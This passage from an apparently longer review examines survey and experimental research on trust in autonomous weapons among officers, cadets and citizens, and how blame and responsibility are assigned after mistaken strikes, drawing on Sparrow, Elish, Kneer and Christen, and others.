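| Change in the technology | Change in trust (scale from 0 to 1) |
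|---|---|
| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −0.31 |

The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did. That gap depends partly on the levels Lushenko chose, which ranged from at most two deaths to hundreds or more. Still, the officers clearly did not base their trust on human control alone.

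The effects can be added together as a rough guide. Full autonomy lowers trust by 0.09 and maximum precision raises it by 0.11, so the average officer would trust a very precise autonomous machine about as much as a moderately precise one that a human helps to control. But when the technology carried out strikes, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12, which maximum precision would barely offset. One officer described this trade, asking for more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

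International regulation raised the officers' trust as much as full autonomy lowered it. Trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that was not significant, although Lushenko emphasises that the regulation was international. The officers seem to have wanted some rules, regardless of who wrote them. These rules bind the commander as well as the machine, so the result suggests that even officers don't regard human control as a sufficient safeguard.

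Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which is predictability-based trust. But the officers simply rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, so some may have been judging the people who would use the technology.

Colonels may also prefer a weapon under human control because they picture themselves controlling it. In that case, they prefer it because they trust their own judgment or don't want to lose authority to a machine. A private in front of the weapon, who will never control it, has neither reason to prefer it.

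In November 2023, Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly five hundred American cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate versions, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission. Perhaps years of being responsible for other people's lives make officers more careful. But the cadets were also much younger, so their generation could explain the difference equally well.

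### Soldiers and cadets who would work beside the weapon

Soldiers disagree widely about how much control they would give a machine. In surveys that Mezzacappa and colleagues ran between December 2023 and September 2024, 88 people, mostly American soldiers, answered open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons. Some would never use one. Others would accept one only if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger. Still others would let the AI identify, target and attack by itself. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not say how many people held each view.

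The soldiers wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon throughout an attack, and above all to have an emergency stop. They wanted this control to keep the machine's mistakes from harming civilians or their own side. Many also wanted the machine to be at least 90 percent accurate in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent accuracy for friendly troops and civilians. A soldier who wants an emergency stop for this reason might no longer care about it once the weapon has proved reliable.

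Human control also burdens the people who provide it. The answers indicated that soldiers would have to stay physically close to an AI system and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working. If soldiers have to stay near a weapon to trust it, the weapon cannot keep them out of danger.

Soldiers who would decide whether to use a weapon said that, to be persuaded, they would want to try it themselves in many difficult conditions or, failing that, get information from other soldiers who had. Mezzacappa and colleagues add that these decision-makers should see results from independent tests. They do not mention anyone who would accept a weapon because a commander vouched for it, but they did not ask about this directly.

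One pilot survey came closer to measuring the effect of a commander's decisions. It asked ten soldiers how confident an AI would have to be in its findings before they acted, under two different rules of engagement. "Weapons tight" normally allows troops to fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander who switches from one to the other changes the consequences of the same machine's mistakes. The pilot could test the questions, but ten soldiers are too few to show much about how soldiers in general would answer.

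The survey in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) is older but much larger. In early 2019, more than 800 cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy said how willing they would be to deploy in a team with combat robots. Almost all were between 18 and 24.

Only 3.3 percent of cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled every function. That rose to 6 percent when the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness fell sharply once the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force in set areas, though 51.7 percent were still willing or somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt call this third robot semi-autonomous. It could well be autonomous under the American definition, since the description given to the cadets does not require a human to select each target.

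The fourth robot could decide to use force independently. About 47 percent of the cadets were unwilling to deploy with it (41.9 percent in the navy, 48.2 percent in the army and 50 percent in the air force). That is slightly short of a majority, although Galliott and Wyatt conclude that most cadets would not deploy with it. Many of the rest were unsure, and only 13.2 percent of the whole group were fully willing.

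The cadets' ratings of possible risks help to explain their answers, although willingness to deploy is not the same as trust. More than 86 percent considered the accuracy of targeting important, and 83 percent said the same of safety. Loss of human control came next at 75.5 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for problems of accountability. Only 53.8 percent considered it important that robots might weaken commanders' authority.

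These cadets were about to become junior commanders. Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a lieutenant is unwilling to deploy with a robot, the soldiers in the platoon are unlikely to trust it. Their argument fits the idea of trust propagation, but the survey included no ordinary soldiers, so it does not test the claim.

An earlier survey, from 2013, found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, including most of the military personnel who answered. Charli Carpenter describes it in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Galliott and Wyatt object that Carpenter's questions were leading and emotive. Their own survey used more neutral wording and still found that cadets became much less willing as the robot became more independent.

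### Citizens in nine countries

Citizens have even less contact with these weapons than cadets do. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 citizens, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers between late January and early March 2026.

People rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). In three of them, the AI did not help to kill anyone:

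- It analysed satellite images to find enemy supply routes.
- It recommended safe evacuation routes.
- It controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications.

The other three involved lethal force:

- It identified possible targets for future air strikes.
- It suggested ways to attack during a battle.
- It ran a defence system that detected and destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

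In a separate question, people said how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7:

| Country | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
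| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

Of the six uses of AI, letting a system destroy enemy units by itself was the least popular in every country. Its average rating across the nine countries was about 4.5, compared with 4.9 for AI that suggests attacks. For non-lethal uses, autonomy made almost no difference. Communications-disrupting drones, which Jungherr and colleagues count as autonomous, averaged 5.1, compared with 5.2 for AI that recommended evacuation routes. People seem to want human control specifically over killing.

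The survey cannot show that the missing human caused the whole drop, because suggesting an attack and destroying a unit are different tasks. But the comparison avoids a problem Michael Horowitz raised in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, and a poll only about autonomous weapons will count this as opposition to autonomy. In the nine-country survey, such a person would probably rate all the lethal uses low, adding little to the difference between them.

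The last two columns of the table seem to contradict each other. People agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, but they rated a machine that destroys enemy units by itself above 4, the midpoint of the scale, everywhere except Britain.

One reason may be the wording, since a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" may make people think of missiles or vehicles rather than a machine that decides who dies. People also find it easy to agree with a principle when agreeing has no consequences for them. The average also leaves out people who did not rate the system. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses. Across the survey, people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no ratings at all, so the averages may overstate how many people accept it.

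Some people may also have sincere objections that they set aside when a weapon seems useful. Jungherr and colleagues found that support for the system that destroys units by itself was much more strongly associated with seeing benefits in AI for society than with objecting to lethal autonomy. People who saw more benefits rated the system 0.74 points higher, while people who objected more strongly rated it 0.17 points lower. Both figures compare people one standard deviation apart on that attitude, which is roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth.

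Older polls found more opposition. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use*, a poll from around the start of 2019, found that 61 percent of people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 percent supported it. In China 60 percent were opposed, yet in 2026 Chinese respondents rated the autonomous defence system almost 5 out of 7 on average.

People may have changed their minds in the seven years between the two polls, as the war in Ukraine made military drones familiar. The questions were also very different. The earlier poll contrasted autonomous weapons with drones whose targets humans select, which drew attention to the lack of human control. The later one presented a defensive system among several more popular uses of AI. Without a survey that repeats the old question, nobody can tell how much opinion has changed.

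### Three reasons to want a human in charge

People may prefer human control because they value human judgment about killing, because they want someone to answer for the result, or because they expect a machine to make more mistakes. A survey that finds a preference for human control fits all three. They lead to different predictions, however, when the machine improves or the human's role changes:

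| Main reason for wanting a human | The machine becomes more accurate than humans | A human approves each attack with no time to check it | A commander answers for the attack but cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Distrust remains | Little reassurance | Depends on how much the commander decided before launch |
| Someone answerable | Distrust remains | Some reassurance | Reassurance |
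| Fewer mistakes | Trust rises | Little reassurance | Little reassurance |

The third reason has the most experimental support. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested how people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China react to information about the risk that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. The information affected support similarly in all four countries, although support was highest in China, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the researchers' institute, Peace Research Center Prague. Lushenko notes that an earlier experiment on Americans, by three of the same researchers, found that the risk of misidentifying targets reduced approval the most.

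The four-country experiment also varied the enemy between a terrorist group and an aggressive state. Earlier American experiments had often used terrorists, so people might have accepted the weapons only because they hated the targets. The type of enemy made no significant difference, which makes it more likely that people were judging the weapon itself, though the experiment measured support for using it rather than trust.

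Galliott and Wyatt report that in an older American experiment, Horowitz's 2016 study, opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. Protecting soldiers is a separate benefit, so better performance may not explain the whole drop. The remaining 27 percent opposed autonomous weapons even when they worked better than weapons with a human at the controls.

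The other two explanations look stronger when pollsters ask opponents for their reasons. Amnesty International (2019), which campaigns for a ban, reported that 66 percent of opponents in the 26-country Ipsos poll said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable. Pollsters asked only opponents this question, so the figures amount to about 40 and 33 percent of everyone polled.

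People do not always know why they hold an opinion. Someone who says that machines must never kill may change their mind on learning that a machine would kill fewer civilians. Someone else may mention accuracy because it sounds more reasonable than disgust. An experiment that varies the weapon's accuracy and measures whether opinions change is therefore better evidence than people's stated reasons.

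Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, offer a way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. They argue that people differ in whether their view is a moral conviction, and in whether they care about what the weapon inherently is or about what it does. In two large American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but opponents' reasons varied. Some attitudes depended on results, especially whether the weapon protected civilians.

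Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of people, and an earlier draft by Horowitz and Maxey (2020) has names that roughly fit them. Each kind would probably react differently to a human commander:

- **Moral instinct.** These people think it is wrong for a machine to kill, whatever the results. They need a human who really makes the decision, and a more accurate machine does not reassure them.
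- **Moral outcome.** They also have moral convictions, but about consequences such as civilian deaths. A commander reassures them if human control saves lives, and worries them if it costs lives.
- **Operational outcome.** They want whatever wins at an acceptable cost. They will do without the commander if the machine does better alone.
- **Technology sceptics.** They doubt the machine without having a strong moral objection to it. A commander who can switch it off may be enough for them.

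A person whose moral conviction is about consequences can speak in moral terms and still respond to information about accuracy. This also means that an average can be misleading. If a human commander reassures half the public and makes no difference to the other half, a survey will find a moderate average effect that matches neither group.

Lushenko's officers and the Australian cadets seem to care mostly about outcomes. The officers reacted most to civilian deaths, and the cadets put accuracy and safety ahead of human control. But the cadets also put loss of control well ahead of accountability, which suggests control matters to them for other reasons too. Galliott and Wyatt think the cadets may have been more worried about machines escaping control than about military responsibility, which officers have to consider anyway.

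These studies provide little evidence on the last two columns of the table. Researchers could tell one group of people that a weapon's operator has three minutes to check each target, and tell another group that the operator has three seconds. Both weapons would make mistakes at the same rate, so accuracy could not explain a difference in trust. People who want someone answerable should trust the two weapons about equally, because an operator approves every attack, while those who value human judgment should trust the weapon with the three-second check much less.

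### Trust in the humans who have control

Someone can want human control without trusting the humans who would have it. A citizen may think the generals are reckless and still want a general to decide, because a general can be tried in court and replaced. Another may prefer the machine because they distrust soldiers and expect it to follow the rules when a frightened or angry soldier would not. A survey limited to whether a human should be in control would record the first person as favouring humans and the second as favouring machines, although both distrust the army.

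The nine-country survey asked people how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. For most respondents, these were foreign powers, so the ratings reflect views of allies and threats more than trust in the people who would command their own country's weapons. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less tended to support military AI more, presumably because they wanted protection from Russia.

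Only Americans and Chinese were rating their own country. Among Americans, each extra point of trust in the United States was associated with 0.06 more points of support for the six uses of military AI. An American with complete trust in the country would therefore support these uses about 0.36 points more than an otherwise similar American with no trust. Support differed by about 2.7 points across the same gap in how beneficial people thought AI was.

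Among Chinese respondents, trust in China had no clear connection with support. Their average trust in their own country was 6.17 out of 7, and when nearly everyone gives a high rating, it is hard to detect how lower trust would affect support. The two results together are weak evidence that trust in one's own state carries over to its military machines. However, Jungherr and colleagues measured support for a set of uses, so the connection could be stronger or weaker for an autonomous weapon.

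Trust in the armed forces would be closer to the question, because the armed forces supply the commanders. How much of that trust extends to a weapon should depend on why people trust the army. Those who trust it because it usually wins and its equipment works may reasonably expect its next weapon to work too, unless that weapon fails. Those who trust it because its officers obey the law and report their mistakes have reason to expect careful use, but not to think that the software can recognise a tractor. For people who trust the army out of patriotism, the feeling could extend to any weapon it uses, good or bad.

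Researchers cannot distinguish these groups by asking only how much people trust the armed forces. They could separate them by telling people about a scandal unrelated to equipment, such as officers covering up abuse in a military prison. If trust in the army's drones then falls, people were relying on the army's character. If trust in the army falls but trust in its drones stays the same, people were judging the drones by something else. For the reverse test, researchers could describe a failed tank programme run by honest officers.

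High trust in soldiers might make people trust an autonomous weapon less. A citizen may trust soldiers to refuse an unlawful order but distrust the politicians above them. An autonomous weapon removes some of the people who could refuse, so this citizen would tell a pollster that they trust the armed forces completely and still have a good reason to fear the weapon.

Trust in the rules that bind commanders may matter as well. In the nine-country survey, people with more confidence in the international order supported military AI more, by 0.10 points for each point of confidence. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people who felt protected by international rules to see less need for such weapons. Among Lushenko's officers, those who favoured approval by Congress also trusted AI more, although that estimate is uncertain. People may accept a powerful weapon more readily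 when they believe somebody can restrain its owner. But neither finding comes from an experiment that varied congressional approval or the international order, so these respondents may simply trust institutions of every kind.

Even when a human is fully in control of a weapon, that person's location can affect how much others trust it. Lushenko, writing for the Modern War Institute, summarizes research published in 2017 by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald on American troops who direct air strikes in support of ground forces. These troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when the ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

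The drones of that time also had human pilots, who flew them remotely, so the troops' preference cannot simply be for human control. They may have thought that a pilot overhead sees more, reacts faster or cares more about the people below. The first two are beliefs about performance, while the third is interpersonal trust. If soldiers under fire find a remote pilot less reassuring than one overhead, they may find even less reassurance in a commander who approved a search area an hour ago and can no longer call the weapon back.

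## Who is blamed and who loses trust when a strike goes wrong

Suppose a captain launches an autonomous drone against enemy armoured vehicles, and it kills a farmer and his daughter on a tractor. The captain had checked that morning that the villagers had left the search area, and the drone had flown forty missions without a mistake. But two days earlier the manufacturer had updated the recognition software, and the new version mistakes a tractor with a raised loader for a vehicle with a gun. Nobody outside the company knew that the update had changed anything important.

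The villagers blame the captain, who sent the drone. A military court finds the captain committed no crime. The government pays the family compensation without admitting fault. The captain's soldiers, who saw how carefully the captain planned the attack, trust the captain as much as before but will not go near the drone.

Blame is a judgment that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or a duty to pay, which courts and governments decide by rules. People can lose trust in something without either one. For example, soldiers can stop trusting a faulty camera without thinking that it deserves criticism. They can also blame a captain for one careless launch and still trust the captain, who has checked everything twice since.

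### Command responsibility

A captain who knowingly orders an attack on civilians personally commits a crime. The separate doctrine of command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or report them for prosecution.

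Command responsibility is hard to apply to a drone because the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which a drone doesn't have. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting command responsibility to such cases, along with accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, think the doctrine has a sound theoretical basis. They see serious problems in applying it to military AI but don't consider them a reason to give it up.

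One likely problem is deciding what a commander "should have known". The captain in the example had no way to learn about the software fault. If another unit had reported a strike on a tractor the day before, and the warning was unread in the captain's inbox, a court might decide differently. NATO's principles for military AI, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, require "clear human responsibility", but under that phrase the responsible human could be the captain, the officer who should have passed on the warning, or the official who approved the update.

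Many wrongful deaths in war lead to no conviction even when humans do all the aiming. A pilot who bombs a wedding, honestly believing it is an enemy convoy, has usually committed no war crime. The captain's acquittal therefore does not by itself show that autonomy has weakened the law.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could commit an atrocity for which nobody deserves the blame. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

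1. War can be just only if it is possible to hold someone morally responsible for the deaths in it.
2. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
3. Programmers do not control a weapon that has learned from experience and makes its own decisions.
4. The commanding officer does not control it either. Blaming the officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
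5. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and armed forces should not use such weapons.

The usual reply to the fourth step is that an officer who launches a weapon accepts the risk that it will hit the wrong target. Officers already accept this risk with artillery. Some shells fall short, and an officer who fires close to a village has to answer for taking that chance. Sparrow answers that holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as the weapon decides more for itself, because the officer then has to answer for the weapon's choices and not just its inaccuracy.

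The reply is strongest when the commander knows the size of the risk. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target on 2 launches in 100. A commander who approves a hundred launches has an 87 percent chance of at least one wrong strike (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and can't call such a strike unforeseeable just because nobody knew which launch it would be. The captain in the tractor case, however, relied on an error rate that the update had made obsolete, so more of the responsibility seems to belong to whoever put the new software into service without testing it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues more generally that responsibility stays with the people who design AI systems and delegate to them.

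Sparrow's argument also applies less well to most weapons of 2026 than to the aircraft he imagined. A drone that looks for one kind of vehicle inside a search area does not form reasons for killing prisoners, and the commander controls much of what it can do. Some people will still die even though everyone took reasonable care. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off even though she had the car checked. Most people would call that an accident and blame nobody. Armies have such accidents too, so the practical worry is that autonomous weapons could make them more common, or make negligence easier to pass off as an accident.

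*Algorithmic Aversion* notes that other critics doubt that a just war requires someone to blame for every death. Still others accept that the responsibility gap exists but think the technology's benefits can outweigh it. If an autonomous drone killed half as many civilians as the artillery it replaced, banning it for the sake of accountability would lead to more civilian deaths.

Even when nobody deserves punishment, somebody may owe the public an explanation. Kneer and Christen cite Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish a gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability, where citizens cannot find out why a public body acted as it did. The farmer's family might accept that the captain is blameless and still stop trusting an army that cannot tell them why the drone attacked a tractor.

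### Blame on the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, writes about who gets blamed in practice, whereas Sparrow's argument is about who deserves blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

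One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon and has three seconds to stop a bad attack is the obvious person to blame. When nobody can recall the weapon, the nearest human is probably the commander who launched it. Elish and Sparrow can both be right, and if they are, people will punish someone who doesn't deserve it. The philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap", and Kneer and Christen discuss his fear that it will produce scapegoats.

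Research on cars partly supports Elish. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. But these human drivers had made real mistakes, so they were not being blamed for something wholly outside their control.

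Zwald and colleagues' three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans were less favourable to Elish. The more autonomous the system was, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians, so the public apparently takes some account of how much an operator can do. But an operator with no control over the attack should get no blame at all, so some unfair blame may remain despite the decline. People who read a clear description of the operator's role may also be fairer than people who see the operator's photograph on the news.

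### Where the blame goes

Zwald and colleagues measured blame on operators but not commanders. Kneer and Christen included the commander in an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, which they based on Sparrow's example. Participants read that a General Smith sends an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for others it was an AI called EMEX2 that could make its own decisions. Everyone rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 ("not responsible at all") to 7 ("completely responsible").

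In a 2023 draft by Kneer and Christen, participants thought a bombing equally wrong whether a human pilot or an AI carried it out. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. They held the general more responsible, by 0.65 standard deviations, when he had sent the AI. The average responsibility of the pilot, human or AI, and the general hardly changed, so participants seem to have assigned the general the responsibility they did not assign to the AI.

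But people gave the AI an average responsibility rating above the middle of the scale, although Sparrow had expected them to baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen worry that people will therefore let humans off too lightly, and write that people partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command who work with an AI. That is true only in the sense that the general was held less responsible than a human pilot would have been. People judged the general more harshly when he worked with the AI than when he worked with Woods.

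This could be an example of Elish's crumple zone, since the general gave the same order in both versions. People may also have reasonably judged that sending an AI to war is riskier than sending an experienced pilot. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a version that varied how thoroughly the general had tested EMEX2 might. If people blamed a general who had tested it for years as much as one who had never tested it, they would be looking for a scapegoat.

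Meier, Wylie and Laham found a similar trade-off in *Who's to Blame?*, where participants judged humans and machines that broke or followed norms in driving, medicine and military decisions. In their third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Kneer and Christen also cite experiments by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in which superiors who delegated a task to a machine were punished less than those who delegated it to a person. The result was the opposite in General Smith's case, so delegating to a machine does not reliably protect or expose a superior.

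### Blame and trust after the same strike

None of these experiments on blame measured trust in the weapon after the strike. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2019) measured both blame and trust. Participants read about a commander who orders an armed drone to protect a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq. The drone spots a car approaching at high speed with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It destroys the car and also kills five children playing near the road.

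There were three versions of the story. In one, a human operated the drone. In another, the drone was autonomous. In the third, it was autonomous and "independently deliberates" between its options before attacking. Participants rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), including "The drone is to blame for the action" and "The drone can be trusted to take the correct actions in the future". Verdiesen and colleagues ran the experiment once with 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, of whom 149 were military, and once with 294 civilians they recruited online. The table gives the average ratings, with two numbers for the two autonomous versions:

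| Participants | Drone in the story | Blame on the drone | Trust in the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch defence staff | Human-operated | 23 | 41 |
| Dutch defence staff | Autonomous | 15 and 18 | 30 and 30 |
| Civilians | Human-operated | 29 | 43 |
| Civilians | Autonomous | 49 and 50 | 40 and 42 |

Defence staff blamed the autonomous drones slightly less than the human-operated one but trusted them clearly less. Civilians blamed the autonomous drones far more than the human-operated one but trusted them about as much. Judging by these averages, how much people blame a weapon is a poor guide to whether they would trust it again.

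The defence staff may have blamed the human-operated drone more because they took "the drone" to include its pilot, who can do wrong, while the autonomous drone may have seemed to them like equipment that failed. That would also explain how they could think the autonomous drone both less blameworthy and less trustworthy. The civilians may have treated it more like a person. *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2017), the thesis behind the Dutch survey, weakens this explanation, at least for the defence staff. How much they saw the drone as having thoughts, goals and free will was significantly related to their trust in it, but not to how much they blamed it.

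The two samples differ in country, occupation and recruitment method, so the contrast between soldiers and civilians may have other causes. The Dutch groups were also uneven, with only 64 people finishing the version with a human operator and 96 finishing one of the autonomous versions. Verdiesen suggests that some people expected a survey about autonomous weapons and gave up when they got a story about an ordinary drone, though a software fault could also explain the gap. Everyone read about a strike that killed children and no one read about a strike that went well, so the results do not show how much trust the strike destroyed.

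Most importantly, nobody rated the commander who had ordered the drone to protect the convoy, so a low blame score for the drone doesn't show whether respondents blamed the commander heavily or not at all.

Zwald and colleagues come closer to covering both the weapon and the human. More autonomy had little effect on trust in the system's reliability, but it lowered both interpersonal trust in the system and blame on the operator. So people blamed the operator less without seeing the machine as better intentioned. They seem to have thought that a more autonomous system works about as well but is harder to trust in the way one trusts a person. This fits the preference for human control in other surveys and suggests that the preference is not only about accuracy. But the blame questions concerned a fatal mistake, while the trust questions concerned levels of autonomy, so the results do not show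 what happens to trust after a mistake.

### Does an answerable officer make the weapon more acceptable?

If people oppose autonomous weapons because nobody would answer for a mistake, support should rise when they learn that somebody will. *Algorithmic Aversion* tested this prediction on 999 American adults in June 2022. In the scenario they read, the commander of a United Nations operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria has to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The researchers then asked them which drone the commander should use.

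Participants in the control group learned nothing about the risk to civilians, and only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. A second group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and roughly 13 percent chose the autonomous one, judging from the reported odds. A third group read the same and also learned that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This added information made no significant difference. But telling people that the autonomous drone made slightly fewer mistakes than the other one raised support to about 60 percent.

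With about 200 people in each group, the experiment would have detected a large effect of accountability but could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points. Participants may also have assumed from the start that some officer would answer for the strike, or not believed the promise. The United Nations mandate could have made both reactions more likely.

A second survey, of 1,037 Americans, makes the first explanation less convincing. Fifty-seven percent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths from an autonomous drone than from a remote-controlled one, and 55 percent said the same of moral responsibility. Most respondents therefore saw something like Sparrow's gap, but they were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than those who didn't see it. When participants in the main experiment explained their choices in their own words,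 they rarely mentioned responsibility and often mentioned mistakes.

These findings concern support rather than trust, but they are evidence against the idea that a government can make people comfortable with an autonomous weapon by naming an officer who will take the blame. Naming an officer gives people no reason to expect fewer civilian deaths, unless they think the threat of punishment will make the officer more careful.

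### How responsible the operator feels

That threat works only on people who feel that the outcome depends on them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers will take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame a machine for them. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) provides some evidence. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to bystanders. They did this without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint.

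In the morally difficult cases, the advice influenced the cadets' decisions. They also said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, even though they made every decision themselves. This was true even with the restrained AI, so the cadets were not simply looking for an excuse for killing.

Salatino and colleagues also used an implicit measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. Researchers usually infer this feeling from indirect signs, such as how short the delay between an action and its effect seems to a participant. The cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult cases, so people may feel that they caused an attack without feeling fully responsible for it. The AI in this experiment was a decision-support system. Nobody knows whether an officer who launches an autonomous weapon feels more responsible, because no one else chose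 to launch it, or less, because the weapon selected the target.

If commanders do feel less responsible, their soldiers have a reason to trust them less, regardless of how well the machine performs. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns leaders against using AI as a substitute for conscience, but adds that a leader who refuses to use AI that could reasonably have spared civilians or protected friendly troops may also be failing in their responsibility. For example, a captain might leave an accurate drone unused to avoid blame, which would protect the captain but not the civilians or troops.

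### Can blaming the commander protect trust in the weapon?

Given Meier and colleagues' trade-off, an army could plausibly protect a weapon's reputation by blaming the commander. If people think the commander drew the search area badly, they have less reason to think the software is bad. Manufacturers would then have a reason to blame the commander, and commanders to blame the software. Kneer and Christen warn that people can manipulate blame in this way to escape it.

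Soldiers may instead lose trust in both, doubting the drone for attacking a tractor and the captain for choosing the drone. In the experiment with business leaders, aversion to algorithms carried over to the person who relied on one. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one, and warns that this could reduce trust in AI generally. If soldiers react the same way, they may distrust other drones after one makes a mistake, even if they blame the captain for it.

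None of the studies in this table measured trust in the weapon and trust in the commander before and after the same failure:

| Study | Whom or what people blamed | What they trusted or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Verdiesen and colleagues | The drone | The drone, after a strike that killed children |
| Zwald and colleagues | The operator | The system, at different levels of autonomy |
| Kneer and Christen | The pilot or AI, and the general | Not measured |
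| Meier and colleagues | Humans and machines | Not measured |
| *Algorithmic Aversion* | Not measured after a strike | Choice between two drones |

The most direct evidence comes from Verdiesen and colleagues, whose results suggest that trust in a weapon does not depend much on whether people blame it. If so, moving the blame from the drone to the captain would do little to increase trust in the drone. Researchers have begun to measure trust and blame together in civilian systems. Mei, Cannon and colleagues do so at different levels of automation in air traffic control and vehicles, and *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* examines both for road accidents.

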